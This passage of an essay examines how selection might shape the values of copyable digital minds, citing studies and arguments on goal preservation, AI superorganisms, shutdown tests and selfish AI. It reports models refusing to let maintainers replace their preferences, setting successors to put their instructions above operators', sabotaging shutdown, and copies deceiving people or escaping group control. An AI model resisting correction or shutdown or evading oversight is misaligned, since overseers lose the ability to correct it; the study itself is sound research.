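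Nief and colleagues found that this kind of transfer is fragile. It occurred when they used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The transfer was weak when the extra set was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

How often the student models showed their teacher's preference also depended on the instruction at the start of the conversation. One group of students learned from a teacher model that favored wolves. Wolves came up in 50.4% of their answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left that instruction out. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

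The researchers mainly tested two small models that anyone can download. The team that discovered the effect had also found it in larger OpenAI models, which it trained through a company service whose methods OpenAI doesn't disclose. Hidden signals might be more reliable in that setting, but on this evidence they are a poor way to spread a value.

Values can also pass from teacher to student without a hidden signal, through text that openly expresses them. If a firm trains a new digital accountant on an old one's letters to clients, the new one may adopt the old one's attitude to slaughterhouses as well as its knowledge of tax law. The value then spreads to another lineage even if the old accountant leaves no extra copies.

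### Whether minds would protect their values

A mind might not let anyone change its values. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would try to improve themselves but would protect their goals from modification. Both tendencies serve a system's present goals, because a better algorithm helps achieve them for as long as the system runs, while a new goal can turn all its future work against them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to want to burn them, it would destroy what it now cares about, so it has a strong reason to refuse.

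Omohundro allows three exceptions. A system might have a peculiar goal about its own goals, such as wanting them to have a certain content. It might delete parts of a long list of goals to save storage if it expected never to need them. It might also make itself value revenge, and let others see this, to deter attacks. Omohundro considers only the last exception interesting.

A fourth exception seems likely when minds compete for customers. Suppose an accountant that cares about animals expects the firm to delete it unless it accepts some retraining. It might agree to care half as much, since that successor would do more for animals than a rival that doesn't care at all. This follows from Omohundro's reasoning, because the accountant still judges the change by its present goals.

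If minds succeeded in protecting their values, their skills would keep changing while each lineage's values stayed the same. Selection could then only change how common each of the population's original values was, but it might do so more thoroughly than before. For example, once a digital accountant's competitors have learned to work as well as it does, its refusal of some clients is the only difference left, and customers will order fewer copies of it.

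However, it may not be possible to keep skills and values apart. A year at the casino could change an emulation's view of gambling as well as its knowledge of gambling law, much as a new job can change a person. Omohundro's argument is also limited to minds that have definite goals, can predict how a change would affect those goals, and can prevent the change. A language model, for example, has no say over its own training unless the people who run it ask.

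In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) gave five open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, imaginary decisions about their own future. The models usually refused to let a maintainer replace their preferences. It is unclear how often, because the results for individual models range from 92% to 100%, while the paper's summary implies an average of 76% at most. In the individual results, the models refused to let their objective be replaced 31% to 97% of the time.

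In another question, the model was told that it was the only system with its preferences, that it would soon be retired, and that it could choose its successor's settings. The models passed on their own preferences in 98% of answers. This may be little more than a habit of leaving settings as they are, though it looks like goal protection. When Hao and Ho asked one of the models about the successor to an unrelated system, it usually kept that system's preferences too.

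Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what the model is. In one version, the dialogues said the model is its preferences and ends when nothing has those preferences any more. The dialogues didn't say that this would be bad or that the model should prevent it. After the training, they asked whether the maintainer could delete the model and give its work to another system.

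| | Approves an identical replacement | Approves an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 47% | 58% |
| Models trained to identify with their preferences | 84% | 13% |
| Models trained to identify with their goals | 95% | 52% |

The trained models accepted deletion more readily than the untrained models did, if an identical system would keep running. For a mind that can be copied, protecting its values and protecting itself are separate aims. An AI accountant that cared only about animals could let its firm delete it without protest if a copy with the same concern took over its clients.

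Training also changed how the models would set up a more capable successor. The untrained models had it follow the operator in 96% of answers, compared with 41% for the trained models that identified with their preferences. The latter trained the successor to regard itself as their continuation in 43% of answers, and had it put their instructions ahead of the operator's in 17%.

The models were answering hypothetical questions and had no means to act on their answers. Still, the answers suggest that resistance to new values depends partly on what developers teach a model about itself. A developer that can strengthen this resistance with 1,200 short dialogues can probably weaken it with similar effort. Omohundro's argument may therefore matter most for minds that nobody else can retrain, such as an emulation that owns the machine it runs on.

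## Whether selection acts on single copies, lineages or larger groups

A mind that people can copy might care about its values but not about which copy carries them. It is then unclear whether we should measure the reproduction of one copy, the whole lineage, or some larger group such as a firm.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents working at once. They ran on the same internal model, and OpenAI moved its agents to a newer version during the 88-hour effort. We could count the 10,000 agents as separate offspring of one original or as a single mind working in many places.

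*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes several ways to count minds that the philosopher David Chalmers discusses. If a mind is a model, there was one mind before the update and another after it. If a mind is one model's part in one conversation, the update replaced each of the roughly 10,000 running agents with a new one, for a total of about 20,000 minds. Chalmers proposes counting threads, which continue when a new model takes over a conversation, so the number stays at about 10,000. Counting by hardware works badly because one conversation can move between many chips and one chip can handle many conversations.

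*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes another option, which is to count computations and ignore individuals. But natural selection depends on reproduction, which produces new individuals. The philosopher Eric Olson (2021) explains that an organism spreads its genes by producing more organisms, not by growing more cells. So we need to know whether the 10,000 agents were more like separate offspring, as seedlings are, or more like parts of one individual, as leaves are.

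Botanists have the same difficulty deciding what counts as one individual. A grove of quaking aspens can be a single root system with many trunks, and *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, mentions one in Utah with around 47,000. Dandelions can make seeds without sex, and in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith describes how the biologist Daniel Janzen treated all the plants that descend from one another in this way as a single scattered individual.

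We can work out how selection acts on values without deciding how many individuals a set of copies contains. Suppose two digital accountants are exact copies of each other, and customers order a million copies of the first and none of the second. If they had chosen the second instead, the population would have the same values. What happens to one copy affects selection on values only if it changes how common the copy's lineage is relative to others.

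The 10,000 agents were more like leaves, which have no descendants, unless OpenAI used some of their memories or instructions as the starting point for later agents. Their ideas did spread, though, because OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents and guide further work with them. An idea could therefore reach thousands of agents even if the agent that thought of it left no copies.

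### Sacrifice among identical copies

If only the lineage counts, selection can favor a copy that gives up its own existence. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition in 1964. A trait that makes individuals help others at their own expense spreads if

rb > c

where c is what the helper loses in fitness, b is what the others gain, and r is how closely related they are. Full siblings have an r of one half, so the gain must be more than twice the loss. For exact copies r is 1, and any gain larger than the loss is enough.

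Suppose an AI accountant has filled its memory with so many old notes that it works slowly. If it lets the firm delete it, it loses the one copy it would have left, but a fresh copy takes over its machine and leaves 1.2 more copies than it otherwise would. Selection favors the sacrifice because the gain of 1.2 copies is greater than the loss of one. If the two were only as closely related as siblings, the gain would count for half as much, or 0.6, and selection would oppose the sacrifice.

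Being identical isn't always enough, though. *The Meaning of Death*, a paper on single-celled parasites that kill themselves, explains that r measures how similar two individuals are compared with the average for everyone they interact with. In the simplest case,

r = (q − p)/(1 − p)

where p is the lineage's share of the population and q is the chance that whoever receives the help belongs to the lineage. If A makes up 20% of all accountants and only other A's receive the help, r is 1. If the help goes to accountants at random, q is also 20% and r is 0. If all accountants are A, the formula gives 0/0, which has no answer. There is then no rival to gain on, so selection neither favors sacrifice nor opposes it.

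Relatedness need not come from shared descent, according to *The inclusive fitness controversy*. If a firm trains two unrelated lineages to hold the same value, they become related with respect to that value.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested Hamilton's rule on simulated robots in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. Groups of eight robots pushed food items to a wall, and each robot's inherited neural network determined whether it kept the reward or shared it among the other seven. The researchers varied r, the relatedness of the robots in a group, and c/b, the fitness a robot lost by sharing divided by the total fitness the others gained. They ran 200 groups for 500 generations under each of 25 combinations of r and c/b, and some groups consisted of eight exact clones. Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever it was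 smaller, which matches Hamilton's rule. The robots couldn't recognise their relatives or remember past encounters, so a mind doesn't have to care about its copies for this kind of selection to work.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Biologists sometimes call an ant colony a superorganism because its workers give up their own reproduction, and often their lives, for the colony. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would produce similar groups among emulations. Each group would consist of related copies willing to let the group delete them when that served their shared aims.

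People get tired and bored, and they need sleep. A group could save an emulation at its most productive moment, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. An emulation that wanted to go on living would try to avoid such work.

The group could also improve faster. It could teach a million copies of the same person in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest to free up the computers they ran on. It could test changes to the emulation software in the same way, although most changes would damage the mind. Some discoveries would work only on that brain, so competitors couldn't use them and the group's lead would grow.

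Members of a group would need shared values and a way to keep them. The group could test copies in staged situations, monitor the running software, and delete each copy before experience had changed its loyalties. Copies that trusted one another could also agree not to make too many copies of themselves. The group could then charge enough to pay for its research without relying on courts to stop unlicensed copying.

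When wages barely cover running costs, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism bid up the price of computing until other emulations couldn't afford it. A country could ban superorganisms, but it might fall behind countries that allowed them. Shulman also imagines a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. People who value their own lives would find this a catastrophe, but a superorganism would rebuild its computers and replace the lost copies.

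Some people might already be willing to join such a group. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive if a machine destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would have a reason to make them care about each other, since it would want all of them to do well.

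The argument depends on rivals that refuse such sacrifices. AI agents in 2026 already start each conversation from a saved state, and nobody asks for their consent before ending it. Every AI company gets this benefit, so it gives no lineage an advantage over the others. Shulman's reasoning therefore applies better to emulations, or to AI agents that could refuse, than to the agents that companies use now.

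If Shulman is right, a billion copies could act as a single competitor. *The Pando Problem* makes the related point that the predictions of game theory depend on whom we count as players, and illustrates it with a person trying to fence one hand against the other, with a toothpick in each. Similarly, a client who hires one copy of a digital accountant to check another copy's work may be dealing with one player rather than two.

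Superorganisms could also combine with one another. Shulman describes treaties enforced by joint teams of inspectors from every group. The groups would regularly restore their inspectors to an earlier saved state, so that none could take home military secrets. If every group joined, they would form a single world authority with no competitors.

### Copies that refuse deletion

Copies stop being identical as they learn, and some may come to value their own survival. Similar differences arise among the nearly identical cells of an animal's body. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, point out that relatedness for the particular trait is what counts. If a mutation makes one cell multiply out of control, its neighbours lack that mutation, so relatedness for this trait is zero. Selfish cells can spread even in a slime mould with an average relatedness of 0.98. Its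 cells gather into a stalk topped with spores, and the selfish ones tend to become spores and leave the stalk to others.

Suppose each copy in a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of starting to put its own survival first. After a month about 3% of the copies would have done so, and after two years about half. If the group restored every copy from a saved file each night, the figure would never rise much above 0.1%.

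Many animals get the same protection by starting life as a single cell. A mutation that arose in the parent's body is then in all the offspring's cells or in none. Similarly, if the group saved a selfish copy, all its later members would be selfish, and the group would do badly against cooperative groups.

Restoring copies every night would also erase what they had learned during the day, unless the group kept some of it and accepted the risk that values would change too. Shulman's scheme depends on copies consenting to deletion, so the group would need a way to delete a copy by force if it no longer consented. A copy that resists may still leave no descendants that outlast its group, just as most cancers die with the animal in which they arise. Howe and colleagues call these cancers short-sighted for this reason. But some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams spread from one animal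 to another, and a copy that reached a machine outside its group's control could likewise start a lineage of its own.

There is a little evidence about how current models regard their copies. *How to Count AIs* describes tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. They did so more often when their instructions said that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. The article interprets this as a sign that at least some models' concern for themselves extends to their copies, but the more dramatic instructions may also have produced more dramatic behaviour. Hao and Ho's training made models more willing to accept deletion if an identical system would continue, so a developer might be able to create the willingness that Shulman's groups need.

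### Chance and the number of competitors

Suppose ten equally large groups supply all the digital accountants. If one of them goes bankrupt after a lawsuit that has nothing to do with its values, a tenth of the population disappears. Among a million independent accountants, such accidents would mostly average out.

Biologists' rule of thumb is that an advantage outweighs chance only if it is larger than about 1/Ne, where Ne is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that reproduce independently. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* gives the example of some bees, wasps and ants with an Ne of about 100, which need an advantage of more than 1%.

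For digital minds that act in groups, Ne is closer to the number of groups than to the number of copies. Suppose there are N groups of equal size, half with A's values and half with B's, and A's groups leave a proportion s more successors in each generation. A standard approximation for A's chance of eventually taking over is

1/(1 + e^(−Ns))

| Number of groups | A's chance with s = 1% | A's chance with s = 10% |
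|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 73% |
| 100 | 73% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | practically 100% |

When only ten groups compete, a group with a 1% advantage is hardly more likely to win than it would be by chance. However, groups may differ by much more than 1%. If one of Shulman's superorganisms learned to do twice as much work as the others with the same computers, it would very probably win even if there were only ten. Having few competitors therefore weakens selection mostly on values that make little difference to a group's success.

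Termites may show this effect. Ewart, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Pervasive relaxed selection in termite genomes*, compared 1,491 genes in three termite species and five species of cockroach, their close relatives. Selection had weakened on 24% to 31% of the genes in the termites, compared with 2% to 4% in the cockroaches. The researchers think the main reason is that a termite colony typically has only one king and one queen, so few of its many insects reproduce. They can't exclude other causes, such as the shelter of a nest. They found no obvious build-up of harmful mutations, perhaps because colonies with many of them die out. Selection among a few groups of digital minds might likewise remove values that ruin a group, while other values spread or disappear by chance.

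### Teams, firms and states

Selection can act on a group even when its members differ. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes an experiment with two strains of bacteria in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours the researchers kept the 30 wells whose mixture was closest to equal, and used each to start two new ones. After 35 rounds the wells still held both strains. When the researchers chose wells at random instead, the faster-growing strain took over every time.

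A digital mind that hid useful results from its teammates might look like the best member of its team, and a firm that copied individual minds would then spread its secrecy. If the firm copied whole teams instead, secretive minds would become rarer, because their teams would do worse.

States are poor candidates for this kind of selection because, unlike beehives, societies don't leave offspring societies that resemble them. One society can replace another, but Rainey compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones. Yudkowsky noted a similar problem with ordinary firms and their spin-offs.

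Digital minds could make firms much better at reproducing. Rainey (2026) suggests in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that a business could put its routines, knowledge and training methods into AI systems and copy those systems to a new place, where they would recruit human staff. Businesses that did this most reliably would become more common, and would tend to keep the people who followed the AI's routines. The values of a firm's digital accountants could then spread because the firm was good at something else, such as finding customers.

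*How to Count AIs* proposes companies that people own but AIs run. An AI in charge of such a company would have good reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, because AIs with different goals might spend the company's money on conflicting projects until it went bankrupt. Most surviving companies would therefore have fairly consistent goals. But bankruptcies only remove some of the companies that already exist. For selection to be cumulative, the survivors would also have to found new companies that resembled them.

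### People and AI as one unit

Selection could also act on a person and an AI together. In the 2023 paper, Rainey imagines a law that requires parents to copy the contents of their AI devices to their children's devices. A child would then inherit its parents' genes along with software that had adapted to its parents. Combinations of genes and software that led to more children would become more common, even though the AI was not part of human DNA. Rainey expects the partners to grow more dependent on each other until the law is no longer necessary. The 2026 paper adds that people could also form partnerships with AI lineages that already reproduce by themselves, though the partners' interests might then conflict.

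Something like this happened when one ancient microbe began living inside another. The inner microbe's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy and have lost most of their genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in a similar position, essential but subordinate, even though they created their partner.

Selecting values this way would be slow because human generations are long. If companies replaced their models every 14 months, a family's AI would go through about 24 models per human generation. The family could keep its AI's memories, but each new model would give the developer another chance to change the AI's values. Rainey also fears that states or religious groups would interfere with what parents pass on. All these changes belong to the transmission term of the Price equation and could easily outweigh any selection among families. A firm that can copy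 its AI systems doesn't have to wait for children to grow up, so selection on values is more likely to act on such firms than on families.

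## Which values would lead to more copies

Selection spreads a value only if minds that hold it leave more copies because they hold it. Selection would not act on a digital accountant's taste in music, which makes no difference to its customers, but it would act on a refusal to work for slaughterhouses, which does. A mind's willingness to be copied, or to let its group delete it, can also affect how many copies it leaves.

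Some values affect the work a mind does for the people who order copies. Others affect how it uses its own resources, such as whether an emulation spends its earnings on another machine or on a holiday. Writers reach very different conclusions about where this would lead, and much of their disagreement is about whether a mind can put off acting on its values while it grows.

### Minds that value reproduction itself

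In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson starts from the claim that selection favors creatures that do whatever leaves the most descendants in the long run. We can describe what a creature does as the product of its beliefs and values. In those terms, an evolved creature will act roughly as though it had accurate beliefs and wanted more descendants than its rivals, at least in the surroundings where it evolved. People behave this way through a jumble of habits and desires that they barely understand.

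Such a jumble can fail when conditions change. For example, the desire for sex stopped producing many children once people had contraception. A creature that knew it wanted descendants could work out how to have them in conditions its ancestors never met. Hanson therefore expects that, after enough further evolution, our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will knowingly value having more descendants.

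Laws and customs would change which behaviors lead to more copies, but selection would still favor the values that produce those behaviors. If a mob punishes everyone who breaks its rules, selection favors those who please the mob, and if a government decides who may reproduce, selection favors those who win its approval. Values that spread in other ways, such as by persuasion, are also subject to selection. Someone may persuade half the world to wear purple, but if the effort leaves that person's family or culture with fewer descendants, fewer people will make that kind of effort later, and purple will go out of fashion.

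Wanting as many copies as possible today would not necessarily lead to the most copies over time, since a lineage that makes more copies than it can support ends up with fewer.

Hanson's argument supports conclusions about behaviour better than conclusions about motives, because a mind that wants descendants as a means to something else may behave exactly like one that wants them for their own sake. The argument also depends on new variation. If none of the original minds values reproduction for its own sake, exact copying will never produce one that does, although redesign could. Hanson adds that there may be several stable outcomes, and that in some of them the minds that reproduce most might also serve other values. But it could be hard to keep a population in such a state for long.

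### Bostrom's two scenarios

A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but few men do. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this as a sign that human preferences have not adapted to modern conditions. Humans reproduce slowly, so this mismatch can last for some time. Emulations might double their numbers in days until competition reduced their incomes to subsistence level, and Bostrom asks what they would have to give up.

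In the first scenario, emulations give up parts of their minds. Engineers learn to separate mental abilities and connect them to parts of other minds. An emulated accountant outsources its arithmetic to a specialist company, then its language, and finally the decisions about its own life. Emulations that still do everything themselves may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and lose out. The economy could end up full of clever components that trade services with one another, with no conscious beings left to benefit.

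This assumes that separate parts work more efficiently than whole minds. Bostrom accepts that this may be false, because an arithmetic component might have to fit one particular language component, and both might have to fit the component that makes decisions. The most efficient package could then be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom claims only that we have no good reason to be confident that it is.

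In the second scenario, whole and conscious minds survive but do nothing except work. Games, jokes, friendship and art came from traits that helped our ancestors but may not help emulations. When margins are thin, an emulated accountant could lose its whole surplus by resting one hour in ten or by using extra computing for its own concerns.

One objection is that many animals survive with wasteful habits, in some cases because of those habits. A peacock's tail shows peahens that he is fit enough to carry it, and human poetry and parties may partly serve the same purpose. Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on display to preserve such habits in digital minds. Much display in nature exists to attract mates, which copies don't need. An auditor who can inspect a mind directly could vouch for its abilities using fewer resources than any display. Some displays, such as expensive fashions, are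 also worthless in themselves.

Minds that like leisure might keep everything they own and survive as a shrinking share of the population. Bostrom would still count this as a great loss, because their rivals would use up resources that could have supported better lives. Property rights might not protect these minds, because stronger rivals could rob them or change the laws. Some of their own descendants could also lose the taste for leisure. Everyone might want such minds to exist in the distant future but leave it to others to pay for them. However, some of them could survive a war over resources by joining the winning side, if minds could permanently bind themselves to an alliance.

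The spread of farming is a partial parallel. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how it happened even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers. Farmland fed more people, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and the world ended up with a way of life that few people would have chosen. For digital minds, Assadi imagines selection for commitment to work, which might mean more joy in working or more fear of working badly. If joyful and frightened digital accountants did equally good work at equal cost, selection would not favor either, even though the difference would matter enormously to them.

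Competition seems much weaker than this today. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks this puts them at a disadvantage. This may be partly because technology changes before selection has time to remove whatever does badly under the old conditions. If progress eventually slowed, selection could have enough time.

### Selfish and deceptive AI

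Hendrycks fears that AI systems will spread at people's expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which builds on Hendrycks's paper, calls traits "selfish" if they increase AI systems' influence at the expense of humans, even if the systems have no selfish intention. For example, an AI system that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors counts as selfish because it reduces people's control.

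Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between states will be so strong that natural selection will shape AI more than developers' wishes do. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. It sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants, but he expects the conditions for this to be missing between AI and people. If he is right, less considerate AI would displace any considerate AI that some developers made.

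Rules provide the clearest example. Suppose one firm tells its accountants never to break the law, while another tells them not to get caught. The second firm's accountants have more options, so even if they rarely break the law, they do better than the first firm's whenever breaking it would be profitable and nobody would notice. For the same reason, Hendrycks expects successful AI agents to deceive people and seek power.

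In the Marginal Revolution post, Cowen replies that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and that most of us don't look for ruthlessness when we hire. People can also write contracts that reward an AI agent for good results, and stop investing in agents that shirk. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly argues that people select technology for its usefulness, and that an intelligent system need not have self-centred aims of its own.

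These replies are most convincing when people can tell how a digital mind behaves. A customer soon notices whether a digital accountant is polite, but may not notice for years that it has hidden a risk.

Copying makes it much easier to discover what a lineage is like. A human accountant who breaks the law once a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught each time, has about a 4% chance of being caught in a 40-year career. If a million copies of a digital accountant did the same, the authorities would catch about 1,000 of them every year. If customers then stopped ordering copies from that lineage, its weak respect for the law would ruin it. But if each caught copy just paid a fine, the other 999,000 would keep their gains. Hendrycks's argument about rules therefore depends partly on whether people blame the copy or the lineage.

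### Expanding first and spending later

Hanson and Bostrom both expect minds with other aims to fall behind minds that put everything into growth. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputes this in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). A mind that wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reason to gather resources as one that wants to fill it with copies of itself, because either will achieve more of what it wants if it ends up with more resources. The first mind can therefore expand just as hard and start creating happy people later.

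Animals don't plan far ahead, so they evolved drives that lead directly to growth. People can plan, but their children often have different values. A digital mind could plan for the distant future and also pass on its values exactly. Christiano expects selection among such minds to favor patience but otherwise not to depend on what they value. Similarly, patient investors earn higher returns and end up with most of the money. Christiano also thinks people's wishes for the distant future are fairly altruistic, and so expects the future to be more altruistic than the present.

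To measure the advantage of patience, suppose two lineages can both expand their resources by 100% a year. The saver reinvests everything, while the spender uses a tenth of its resources on animals and so grows by only 90%. The logarithm of the spender's odds then falls by 0.1 a year, the difference between the growth rates. For the spender's share of their combined resources to fall from 99% to 1%, the logarithm must drop by 9.19, as in the earlier examples, which would take about 92 years. If growth were ten times as fast, the difference would be 1 a year and the fall would take about 9 years.

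| Share of resources spent on other ends | Time to fall from 99% to 1% at 100% growth | At 1,000% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92 years | 9 years |
| 1% | 920 years | 92 years |
| 6 billionths | 1.5 billion years | 150 million years |

The figures assume that the lineages reinvest continuously. If they reinvested only once a year, the times in the first row would be about 179 and 96 years.

The last row gives the approximate disadvantage of postponing spending. A lineage that waits must still store its aims, and a 1,000-word description of them takes up about 6,000 bytes, or 6 billionths of the size of a mind with a trillion bytes of weights. Even if the extra text slowed growth in proportion, copies would fill all the available room long before the difference mattered.

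The spender also does badly by its own standards if it would be just as happy to help animals later. By the time the saver's resources have grown a billionfold, the spender's have grown about 126 million-fold. The saver could then give animals eight times as much as the spender has in total.

#### Patience for bad aims

Patient people can have good or bad aims, so selection for patience could favor either. *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a critique of Christiano's argument, models a population in which 1% are patient people with values like Christiano's, who spread at a rate of 1.5. Another 0.2% are patient fanatics, who spread at 1.8, and the rest think only about the short term and spread at 1. The share with values like Christiano's rises to just over 20%, then declines as the fanatics take over. The growth rates are invented, but the example shows why patience alone can't secure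 a good future. The critique adds that careful people may hesitate to take drastic action, and that reckless people may shape the future even though they don't care about it.

A commenter on Christiano's post suggests that the first minds people know how to build with stable values and long plans may be less efficient than minds without these features. They could then lose to those minds before their patience gave them an advantage.

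### Values that cannot wait

Some values lose their point if a mind postpones acting on them. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Carlsmith (2025) examines the idea that good agents can always copy their rivals' strategies, and lists ways it might fail. The accountant's concern for animals could take several forms, and only some of them would still have a point if the accountant acted on them later.

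| What the mind values | What happens if it expands first |
|---|---|
| Founding animal sanctuaries one day | It can found more of them later |
| Helping the animals that are alive now | They die before it acts |
| Never working for a slaughterhouse | It breaks its rule in the meantime |
| Keeping people safe | It has to pay for their protection from the start |
| Having an enjoyable life itself | It benefits only if it survives the expansion |
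| Expanding for its own sake | It has nothing to wait for |

Suppose a slaughterhouse offers work to a digital mind that is an accountant. If the accountant wanted to found animal sanctuaries and was willing to wait, it would take the job and save the money. An accountant with a rule against such work would refuse, earn less and leave fewer copies. Selection could therefore preserve the long-term goal of helping animals while removing rules against taking part in harming them. It could also remove rules against lying, stealing and exploitation if rivals gain by breaking them.

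Carlsmith mentions several other handicaps. The fastest way to expand might cause great suffering, so a mind that cares about suffering couldn't use it. A mind that stops to ask whether its plans are right may lose to one that doesn't. A mind that doesn't care what its successors value needn't spend resources checking.

The hardest case is a rival that values only expansion, which Carlsmith compares to a locust. It might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy slightly sooner, though it is uncertain how much time this would save. A mind that wanted to use the galaxy later couldn't copy this strategy without destroying the resources it wanted. It also couldn't make a deal with the locust. Most competitors would rather agree to slow down than waste resources they all want, but a locust has no other use for them. Carlsmith also thinks a world of locusts might be less bleak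 than it sounds, because its inhabitants would still have to be highly intelligent, and any mind that can understand itself may turn out to be conscious.

Postponing action on its values also helps a lineage only if the wait eventually ends. When there is no more room to expand, the lineage can start using its resources for what it values, provided its neighbours can't take them. If attack is easier than defence, it may have to keep building weapons and postpone the sanctuaries indefinitely.

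### Kindness that pays immediately

Some good behaviour helps a mind to spread straight away. Millidge (2025) points out in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that human kindness and loyalty evolved under fierce competition. A group whose members help one another can beat individuals who fight alone. Anger at cheats may be useful because it makes cheating less rewarding.

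Competition doesn't always lead to a single winning type. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet there are many kinds. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. The same could happen with digital minds. If criminals learned to exploit the weaknesses of the most popular digital accountant, customers would have a reason to choose a different one.

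According to Millidge, cooperative values are likely to evolve among minds that have roughly equal power, gain from trade, communicate well, remember how others have behaved, and have a limited ability to calculate. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out in every case whether stealing would benefit them. A mind that could work this out might cooperate almost all the time without valuing honesty.

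Digital minds that cooperate with one another may still have no reason to be kind to people, who could soon be much weaker than them.

### When helping people is an advantage

Lo and Zhao use a model of coevolution to look for conditions under which selection would favor AI systems that help people, even though helping slows the systems' growth. In each generation, an AI agent either gives up a fraction of its resources to help people or uses them all to copy itself. General benefits to people can't make helping spread, because unhelpful agents share in them. For example, if helpful agents make a country rich enough to build more data centres, unhelpful agents can use them too.

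Helpful agents must therefore get something that the others don't. If people reward them with enough extra resources to make up for what they lose by helping, selection favors agents that always help. This resembles Hamilton's rule, except that people's skill in rewarding the right agents takes the place of relatedness.

Helping can be worthwhile even without such payments. Copies in a lineage share weights and machines, so one failure can disable them all. Suppose this happens with probability p in each generation, and that people restart agents which have helped them with probability a and the others with probability 1 − a. Let k be the lineage's ability to restart its own agents, divided by people's ability to do so. The lineage then grows fastest in the long run if the share of its agents that help is

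h = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − a)/(2a − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2a − 1)

provided that a is above one half. If the result is negative, h is zero, and if it is above one, h is one.

The first term is the value of helping as insurance. If people restarted only helpful agents, a lineage that never helped and couldn't restart itself would disappear at the first failure, while one that always helped would grow more slowly in every normal generation. As with the bold and cautious accountants, a mixture can do better than either extreme. The second term subtracts the protection that unhelpful agents get when people restart them by mistake, and the third subtracts the protection that the lineage provides for itself.

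Suppose the failure comes once in 50 generations on average and helping costs 5% of an agent's resources.

| Accuracy of people's choices | Lineage's ability to restart itself, compared with people's | Share of agents that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% |
| 90% | 0 | 28% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 23% or more | 0 |
| 77% or less | 0 | 0 |

So even with perfect judgement, people would get help from fewer than half of the agents in this example. A small error rate or a little independence would reduce the share further.

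The result also assumes that agents in the same lineage decide separately. If they all make the same choice each time, they can't spread their risk, and the lineage does best by either always helping or never helping. In this example, a lineage that couldn't restart itself does best by always helping if people's accuracy is above about 92.5%, and by never helping if it is lower. At 90% accuracy, a lineage whose agents decide separately would give people 28%, while one whose agents all make the same choice would give them nothing.

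#### How the advantage disappears

Selection can undermine the conditions that made helping people worthwhile. A lineage that invests in its own repairs needs people less. Even without better technology, a growing AI population can outnumber the people available to restart its members, so each agent can expect less in return for helping them. There may also be too few people to check which agents help.

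Lo and Zhao find that when people can't judge behaviour reliably, weak penalties don't deter unhelpful agents, but very strong ones can make agents benefit more from looking helpful or evading control than from helping.

Even where selection favors some helping, that help may not be enough for people to survive. In the model, helpful actions increase human population growth and other actions reduce it, and both effects grow stronger as the ratio of AI to people rises. A shrinking human population can restart fewer agents, which makes helping less valuable and can speed up the decline. However, if the agents can't restart themselves, they decline too, which keeps them from driving the human population to zero.

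The model treats human growth as a simple response to AI behaviour, but in practice people who noticed they were in decline could change their laws or stop making copies. Its conclusions are most useful as a list of what to watch, especially how well people can tell which agents help them and how long AI systems can run without people.

### Experiments with language-model agents

Early experiments on selection among language models tested generosity. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), twelve agents played a game in which one player gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. Everyone does well if all players give, but each does better by keeping its own resources. Players could see how their partners had recently behaved, and never played with the same partner twice.

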